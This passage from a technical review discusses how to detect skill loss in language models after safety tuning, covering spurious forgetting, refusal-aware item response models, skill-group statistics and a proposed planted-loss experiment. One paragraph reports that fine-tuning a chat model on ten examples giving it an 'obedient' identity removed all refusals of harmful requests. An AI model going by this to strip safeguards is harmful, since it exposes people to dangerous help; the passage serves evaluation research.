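4. They retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions, going through them once, and tested the copies on the other half.

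The retrained copies answered nearly all of the held-out questions when retraining began within those first 150 steps, and 96 percent when it began at the end of training on new people. Nobody can work out one fictional person's birthday from another's, so the facts must still have been in the weights. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply existing knowledge to a task. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that this alignment typically affects only the first few tokens of a response, which would explain why so little retraining restores it.

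Palit and colleagues found both hidden and lasting forgetting in similar experiments. In one, recall of old facts collapsed, partly returned while the model was still training only on new facts, and then slowly declined. Recall collapsed because training on the new facts moved the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, towards the answers common in the new data. This hid the old facts but left the differences between them mostly intact. The later decline came from separate changes to each fact's representation, which accumulated and did not reverse. A single accuracy measurement cannot distinguish the two processes.

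They then tried to undo the shared movement in OLMo 2 1B, a small pretrained language model. Singular value decomposition splits the change in a weight matrix, ΔW, into simple parts ordered by size. They subtracted the largest part from each matrix:

W<sub>edited</sub> = W<sub>after</sub> − σ<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup>

where σ<sub>1</sub> is the size of that part and u<sub>1</sub> and v<sub>1</sub> give its direction. The edit brought back most of the old facts, while removing a random part of the same size had no effect. This offers a test that requires no retraining, though it needs access to the weights and also lowers recall of the new facts. The evidence comes from factual recall in one pretrained model, so it is uncertain whether the edit would work on reasoning skills or after safety tuning.

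Retraining is also harder to interpret for skills than for facts. Practice on some chemical equations helps with others, so a model that had lost the skill could relearn it and appear to have kept it. A similar model that never had the skill is a useful control. If the tuned model recovers with 50 examples and the control needs 5,000, much of the skill probably survived. Giving the untuned model the same retraining shows how much it helps a model that has lost nothing.

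### Item response models that include refusals

Test designers face a similar problem when students leave questions blank. Counting a blank as wrong assumes that the student didn't know the answer, and ignoring it assumes that blanks are unrelated to ability. De Boeck and Partchev (2012), in *IRTrees*, describe a tree model that needs neither assumption. It first predicts whether a test taker answers, and then whether the answer is right:

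P(refused) = 1 − A

P(wrong) = A(1 − C)

P(right) = A × C

A = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>)</sup>)

C = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>2</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>)</sup>)

Here θ<sub>1</sub> is the test taker's willingness to answer and θ<sub>2</sub> is the ability the test is meant to measure. For each item, β<sub>1</sub> is how readily it gets an answer and β<sub>2</sub> is how easy it is. In the opening table, refusals lower A from nearly 100 to 71 percent and leave C at about 70, while damage leaves A unchanged and lowers C to 50. A third step could cover unreadable answers.

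For a single matched pair, a developer can apply the earlier skill-group test twice, first to whether the model answered and then to whether its answers were right. If the tuned model refuses mainly the questions it would have got wrong, the second comparison will make it look more accurate than it is. Pan and colleagues' second pass reduces this bias by getting answers to the refused questions.

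The closest application to language models concerns political opinions. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) first modelled whether a model avoided a political question, then whether its answer leaned left or right. They found that standard models often avoided taking a position rather than showing a bias. Their 630 test takers were far from independent, because they were 105 runs of each of six models. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) covers something like the first step alone. It uses a model's confidence and the question's difficulty to predict whether the model declines to answer a multiple-choice question. No published study appears to have applied a tree to language models with refusal as the first step and correctness as the second.

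The nominal response model, which R. Darrell Bock published in 1972, treats each possible response as a category of its own. The chance of response k is

P(k) = e<sup>a<sub>k</sub>θ + c<sub>k</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>m</sub> e<sup>a<sub>m</sub>θ + c<sub>m</sub></sup>

where c<sub>k</sub> is how attractive the response is to a test taker of average ability (θ = 0), a<sub>k</sub> is how that changes with ability, and the sum runs over all the responses. Refusal could be one of the categories. Suppose an untuned model answers correctly 70 percent of the time, answers wrongly 28 percent and refuses 2 percent. If tuning raises only the c of refusal, by 3.0, these become 50, 20 and 30 percent. The score falls by 20 points, but right answers still outnumber wrong ones by 2.5 to one. A damaged skill would lower that ratio.

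Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that *Every Wrong Answer Counts* is the first study to apply this model to language models. They tested 189 language models on 31,554 multiple-choice items and added terms for habits such as favouring a particular option position. Their version correctly predicted whether held-out answers were right or wrong 84.0 percent of the time, compared with 82.3 percent for the best model that used only right-or-wrong marks. The choice of wrong answer also revealed about as much about ability as whether the answer was right. But the study cannot detect refusals, because they recorded only the relative probabilities of the answer options.

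The tree is probably the better starting point for safety tuning, since it puts willingness to answer on a separate scale. Bock's model uses a single θ to account for both refusals and knowledge.

### When the cause matters

If a person asks a chemistry question and gets no usable answer, it doesn't help them that the knowledge is still in the weights. How often the model fails with an ordinary prompt matters more to them, and a developer measuring this should count refusals and unreadable answers as failures. The cause matters to the user only if there is an easy remedy, such as adding an example to the request.

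The cause matters much more to someone judging what a model could do, such as whether it could help a person make a weapon. A refusal is weak evidence about the underlying capability. In another experiment by Zheng and colleagues, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it an obedient new identity lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100 percent to zero. If tuning has only made dangerous knowledge harder to draw out, someone who can fine-tune the model may be able to restore access to it with just as little training.

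When a model fails at a skill after alignment training, an evaluator can't assume that the underlying knowledge is still there. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies and concluded that it remains an open question whether safety training changes a model's outputs without fully changing its internal representations. The evaluator therefore has to try to draw out that specific skill, with better prompts and brief retraining, before concluding that the model lacks it.

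## How do the methods compare on the same loss?

In the invented benchmark, the model passes 700 of 1,000 items both before and after safety tuning, but falls from 70 to 50 passes on the 100 items that need one particular skill. Across the methods, detecting this loss depends mostly on whether somebody has labelled those 100 items.

### The arithmetic

If each version answers each item once, independently, we again expect 35 lost and 15 gained items in the skill group, and 175 lost and 195 gained among the other 900.

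| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70% − 70% | No change |
| McNemar's test on all items | (210 − 210)² / 420 | 0 |
| Count of lost items | 35 + 175 | 210 |
| One ability, Rasch model | Equal totals | No change |
| One ability, two-parameter model | Depends on the skill items' discrimination | −0.07 to +0.05, standard error 0.09 |
| Accuracy in the skill group | 50% − 70% | −20 points, standard error 6.8 |
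| McNemar's test in the skill group | (35 − 15)² / 50 | 8, exact p = 0.007 |
| Skill-group interaction | ln(15/35) − ln(195/175) | −0.96 logits, standard error 0.33, p = 0.003 |

An unchanged model would also lose 210 items by chance. If the items had four options, Harmon and colleagues' correction for guessing would lower the loss from 21 to 18 percent of the items, and would do the same for the unchanged model. Only a null run shows that chance alone would produce a loss this large.

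The methods in the last three rows all detect the loss if the developer named this skill before looking at the results. If the developer instead searches through 50 skill groups, the Bonferroni limit is 0.05 / 50, or 0.001, which requires an estimate about 3.3 standard errors from zero. The interaction is only 2.9 standard errors from zero, and treating the two versions as unrelated samples gives 3.0, so both fall short. False-discovery control doesn't help when only one group is damaged, because the smallest p-value must meet the same limit of 0.001.

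These are expected counts, and real ones would vary. If the developer repeated the comparison many times, the interaction would detect this loss about 83 percent of the time as a single planned test and about 36 percent in the search.

### What pairing and repeated answers add

Pairing helps little here because the example gives every item the same chance of a pass. Wang's curve suggests that about half as many answers would change on real benchmarks. Suppose the skill group has 25 lost and 5 gained items, and the rest have 82 lost and 102 gained. Both models still pass 700 items overall. An unpaired test uses only the number of passes in each group, which is unchanged, so its result stays at 3.0 standard errors. The paired interaction is now −1.83 logits with a p-value of 0.0004, and McNemar's test on the skill group gives a p-value of 0.0003. Both p-values are below the corrected limit.

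Collecting a second answer to every item from each version would also raise the chance of finding the loss in the search, from 36 to about 80 percent in the original example. This works only if the model samples its answers with some randomness. Even then, the extra answers show only that the model got worse at these 100 items, and the developer needs more items to show that the skill itself declined.

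### Three other kinds of loss

Suppose the same fall in accuracy, from 70 to 50 percent, affects 100 items that have nothing in common. About a tenth of the items in every skill group are then damaged, and small gains on the rest cancel the loss. With only one answer per item, none of the methods detects the loss.

A developer can detect that something changed by collecting repeated answers to each item. In this example, the average of (p − q)², the squared change in each item's chance of a pass, is 0.0044. With ten answers per item from each version, a developer would detect that change about three times in four, and with twenty, almost always. Identifying which items changed takes far more answers: with false-discovery control, roughly 160 per item from each version, or 320,000 in all.

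*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) tested single items in this way for switches from one commercial model to another. With 50 answers per item from each model, it found 457 reliable changes among 2,700 comparisons. With one answer each it found none, because two single answers can never differ significantly. Even with 50 answers, the test would often miss the loss in our example, because a fall from 70 to 50 percent is only about two standard errors at that sample size.

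The same caution applies to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), which compared models before and after training them to judge their own abilities. With 32 attempts per question, only 32 of 4,848 comparisons showed a change, all in coding. The paper notes that small changes may have gone undetected. A fall from 70 to 50 percent would be only 1.7 standard errors, so the comparisons could have missed a fair number of losses that size.

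Suppose the loss is uniform, with every item falling from 70 to 65 percent. The average score detects this best. It drops by 5 points with a standard error of 2.1, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.017. The Rasch ability drops by 0.23 with a standard error of 0.10, which is the same evidence on another scale. In a skill group of 100 items, the 5-point drop has a standard error of 6.6 points and would usually go undetected. The interaction is zero because every item falls by the same amount.

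**A skill with 10 items.** If a skill has 10 items and falls from 7 passes to 5, the standard error is 21 points and neither accuracy nor the interaction detects the loss. Even a fall from 7 passes to none gives a p-value of 0.016, which is significant in a planned test but not in a search through 50 groups. Accuracy with repeated answers is the best method here. Ten answers to each item from each version reduce the standard error to 6.8 points, the same as for the 100-item group. But one odd item still makes up a tenth of the evidence, so writing 90 new items would be a better use of effort.

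### What each method needs

| Method | Data needed | What it detects | What it misses | Usable with one matched pair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score with McNemar's test | One answer per item from each version | A general decline | Losses that gains offset | Yes |
| Lost and gained items, compared with null runs | At least two runs of each version; ten or more for mild damage | Changes of any pattern | Which skill changed | Yes |
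| Repeated tests of single items | About 160 answers per item and version, for a fall from 70 to 50% | Which items changed | Smaller changes; whether the items share a skill | Yes, at high cost |
| Accuracy by skill group | Labels chosen in advance and about 100 items per group | A fall in a labelled skill | Unlabelled skills and mild losses in small groups | Yes |
| Skill-group interaction | The same | A skill that fell further than the rest | A general decline; unlabelled skills | Yes |
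| One ability with person-fit | Item properties calibrated on other models, preferably 100 or more | A general decline; passes that shift from easy items to hard ones | Many losses confined to one skill | Yes, if calibrated items exist |
| DIF tests of single items | About 100 models per group, or at least 40 matched pairs | Items that the same tuning makes harder for many models | Damage specific to one model | No |
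| Invariance tests | Roughly 200 to 300 matched pairs | Changes in how items relate to ability | Damage specific to one model | No |

### Does psychometrics beat accuracy by skill group?

In the main example, a developer who reports accuracy in each skill group, with paired error bars, a null run and a correction for the number of groups, would find the loss about as often as one who estimates the interaction. The accuracy result is also easier to explain, because readers can understand "20 fewer right answers in 100" without learning a new scale. Estimating a separate ability for the skill adds no information, because under the Rasch model with equally difficult items, that ability is the group's accuracy expressed in log odds.

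The interaction is better than accuracy by skill group when tuning shifts performance across the whole benchmark and the groups differ in difficulty. Suppose tuning makes every item one logit harder. A group that started at 95 percent falls by 7.5 points, and one that started at 50 percent falls by 23. Accuracy by skill group makes the second group look three times as damaged, but the interaction correctly shows no difference between them.

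This advantage shrinks on multiple-choice exams, because guessing limits how far scores on hard items can fall. If ability drops by one unit on four-option items that follow the three-parameter logistic model with a discrimination of 1, the log odds of a correct answer fall by 0.95 on items two units easier than the model's original ability, but by only 0.47 on items one unit harder. With an interaction that ignores guessing, tuning would wrongly appear to have done less harm on the hard items.

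Item response theory can also compare the two versions when they answered different items, which raw accuracy cannot do. Developers often replace old benchmarks, so results for an earlier checkpoint may cover items that nobody uses any more. *Growing Pains*, by Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, estimates the properties of each new benchmark's items while holding those of older anchor items fixed, which keeps old and new ability estimates on one scale. With 100 anchor items per dataset, the method predicted models' full scores to within 2 to 3 points on average. Reliable results took about 100 reference models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, while 25 were enough on MMLU.

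That is useful for tracking general ability over time, but an average error of 2 to 3 points is large compared with many hidden losses. The prediction also assumes that abilities correlate as they usually do, and a model that had lost a single skill would violate that assumption.

The other use for psychometrics is research across many models. If a developer applies one tuning recipe to 100 checkpoints, DIF tests, unlike accuracy by skill group, can find single items that the recipe tends to damage without anyone having to label skills first.

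### Finding skill groups automatically

The results depend almost entirely on the labels, so it matters who chooses them and how fine they are. Subject names may make poor labels. Jiang and colleagues analysed which MMLU-Pro items models tend to pass or fail together, and the four main dimensions they found seemed to reflect kinds of reasoning more than subjects. Items within psychology or physics could differ substantially on these dimensions. Developers can also divide a skill into parts, as *CapTrack* does by scoring citations separately for use, format and source.

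Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, build groups with the help of both a language model and test results:

1. A language model reads the questions and reference answers, but not the tested models' responses, and proposes ten ways to divide the items.
2. It sorts every item into a group under each proposal.
3. The program scores each proposal by how much more consistent every tested model becomes within the groups, and how much further apart the models' averages become.
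4. It keeps the best division and repeats the process inside each group until further divisions add too little.

The trees were built from 1,500 items per benchmark and checked on another 1,500. In an ablation experiment, the order of the weak groups had a rank correlation of 0.94 between the two halves, and accuracy in the selected weak groups averaged 13.6 points below the benchmark average. Choosing among the proposals at random gave almost the same correlation, 0.93, but a gap of only 1.5 points. Using test results to choose therefore helped find larger weaknesses, but it doesn't seem to explain the stable order, which may come from the language model's sensible groupings.

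Their most relevant example compares two releases from one family. On DROP, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 differed by only 0.7 points overall, but the newer model was 41.2 points worse on computation with large numbers. The strength of this evidence depends on how many items were in that group. The program's settings require at least 100 items per group, and with that many, a gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But several of the reported percentages would also fit groups of around 20 items, and in a group of 17, a 41.2-point gap is seven answers. The gap is also the largest of many, so it probably overstates the true decline. The two releases may also differ in every part of their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of safety tuning.

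The default settings would miss the loss in the invented benchmark even if the language model proposed the right division. Separating the 100 skill items from the other 900 improves consistency by 0.0022 and the spread between the two versions by 0.0011, an average of 0.0017. The program multiplies this average by 0.2 as a penalty for uneven groups, which leaves 0.0003, and it stops dividing when the best score is below 0.001. A developer looking for narrow losses would need to lower that limit and weaken the penalty, which would also produce more false groups.

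Automatically generated groups of test items can mislead. Jiang and colleagues analysed 1,000 simple deduction puzzles and found three clear clusters. The clusters mostly corresponded to the correct answer, such as "wolf" or "mouse", so they seemed to reflect which animal a model tends to name more than how well it reasons.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) examined whether error patterns persist on new data. On a long-document benchmark, the error rates of 20 of 34 candidate groups differed from those of the remaining items by at least 10 points. Only one group's difference exceeded a threshold based on randomly shuffled labels, and it shrank from 36 points to 5 on held-out items. SliceLine, a tool that searches for groups with many errors, had found groups on the same benchmark with error rates of 85 to 93 percent.

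Holding items back greatly reduces power, though. If a developer searches one half of the invented benchmark and saves the other for confirmation, each half has only 50 skill items. The chance of finding the loss in a search through 50 groups then falls from 36 percent to about 11 percent. It is better to search the whole benchmark and then write new items for the groups that stand out.

### Public data with results for each item

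Researchers could test these methods on existing data if public collections contained enough matched pairs. The largest collections were built for other purposes.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a shared format and repository for test results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Answers to individual items are optional, so many entries contain only averages. The only required details about a model are its name and how the evaluator accessed it, so a researcher would need other sources to identify which entries are the same model before and after a training stage.

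Combining entries from different sources would be risky even then. Evaluators once reported MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B, because they used different testing software. That gap is larger than most of the losses a developer would look for. Across the 31 source formats, an average of only 23 percent of records include the sampling temperature, so a researcher often cannot check whether two runs used the same settings.

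*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by running 65 models on all 109,564 items of its dataset, WILD, with the same software. But WILD doesn't include both the base and instruction-tuned versions of any model. It has four Llama base models without their instruction-tuned versions, and instruction-tuned models from other families without their base models. Researchers can still use WILD to estimate item difficulties for scoring a pair from outside the dataset, though with 65 models the standard error of each difficulty is at least 0.25.

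The most likely public source of pairs is the Open LLM Leaderboard. Krumdick and colleagues criticise it because most of its thousands of models are adaptations of a few base models, but this helps here because many models share a known starting point. Jiang and colleagues include results from its second version in OpenEval, their collection of more than 8 million item-level responses. Such pairs would rarely isolate safety tuning, because developers trained the models on many kinds of data. They would also count as only a few independent families, because they share so few base models.

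Base models are also harder to compare because they give fewer readable answers. *STONIC* (2026) compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on questions about values. The share of readable answers was higher in every tuned version, by a median of 35 percentage points. On two of the measures, the base models gave too few readable answers for any comparison. A study of lost skills would do better to start from checkpoints that already follow instructions.

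### An experiment with planted losses

No published study appears to have run DIF or invariance tests on many matched pairs before and after safety tuning. Nor does any appear to have planted a known loss of skill during tuning and compared how often different methods find it. Several come close:

- Chen and Jumelet used matched pairs, but they studied post-training as a whole, and nobody knows the true size of the losses.
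- Dhar and colleagues ran DIF tests on about 100 models, but between languages.
- Fonseca Rivera and colleagues planted changes and measured detection rates, but they used prompts to make models more cautious and did not remove any skill.
- *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) planted real damage. In one case, it retrained a classifier after corrupting 40 percent of the labels in a fifth of the classes. It also built 70 before-and-after pairs from small language models. Its aim was to decide whether an update was worse overall, and not to find which skill had suffered.
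- Repantis and colleagues planted one error pattern in simulated results with 115 to 160 items. Their procedure confirmed a 15-point difference less than 10 percent of the time, and needed 36 to 47 points to reach about 80 percent.

An easy first step would be to follow Repantis and colleagues. A researcher runs one unchanged model twice, then edits the second run's results, turning some passes in a chosen skill group into failures and the same number of failures elsewhere into passes. Each method can then be tested on whether it detects a loss of known size. This would check the arithmetic above on realistic answers, but real damage might spread to related skills in ways that the edits don't reproduce.

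The full experiment would damage real models.

Twenty small, openly released, instruction-following model checkpoints from ten families would be enough, and their size would keep the compute for each training run low. Each checkpoint would get the same safety tuning twice, once unmodified and once with a deliberately planted capability loss.

To plant a known loss, the researcher mixes wrong answers for one skill, such as computing molar mass, into the safety examples. Extra training on other skills keeps the total score steady. A separate test of 1,000 new items for the damaged skill, which the compared methods don't use, measures the true loss with a standard error of about two points. The researcher adjusts the number of wrong answers until the true loss is about 5, 10 or 20 points. Damaging each of five skills in each of 20 checkpoints gives 100 models for each size of loss. Further sets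 of models would have scattered losses, a uniform loss, and a loss in a skill with only 10 benchmark items.

Training on wrong answers might teach a model to answer badly without removing what it knows. Brief retraining would show how often this happens. Training a few models to refuse questions about the skill, or to answer them in an unreadable format, would also show which methods wrongly count these behaviors as lost skill.

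The researcher runs the benchmark on every checkpoint at least twice before tuning and twice afterwards. The researcher also safety-tunes 100 models with different random seeds and no planted loss. These null runs show how often each method raises an alarm when safety tuning is the only cause of change. Some of those alarms may be genuine side effects, so the researcher should test them on new items before calling them false.

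The main result would be how often each method finds the planted loss with its threshold set to allow false alarms in 5 percent of null runs. With 100 damaged models, a detection rate of 80 percent would have a standard error of 4 percentage points, or somewhat more because models in the same family are related. The researcher should also record how often each method identifies the damaged skill, how many undamaged skills it wrongly flags, how far its estimate is from the true loss, and how many answers it needs. Half of the analyses should use prepared labels and half should use automatic discovery.

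If results from the invented benchmark carry over, accuracy by skill group and the interaction will each detect about four in five of the 20-point losses when the skill is named in advance, and a little over a third in a search through 50 groups with one answer per item. The interaction should detect more than accuracy by skill group only in models where tuning also weakened everything else. The 60 models with the same damaged skill would also allow a first trial of single-item DIF tests, although these models would come from only 20 starting checkpoints.
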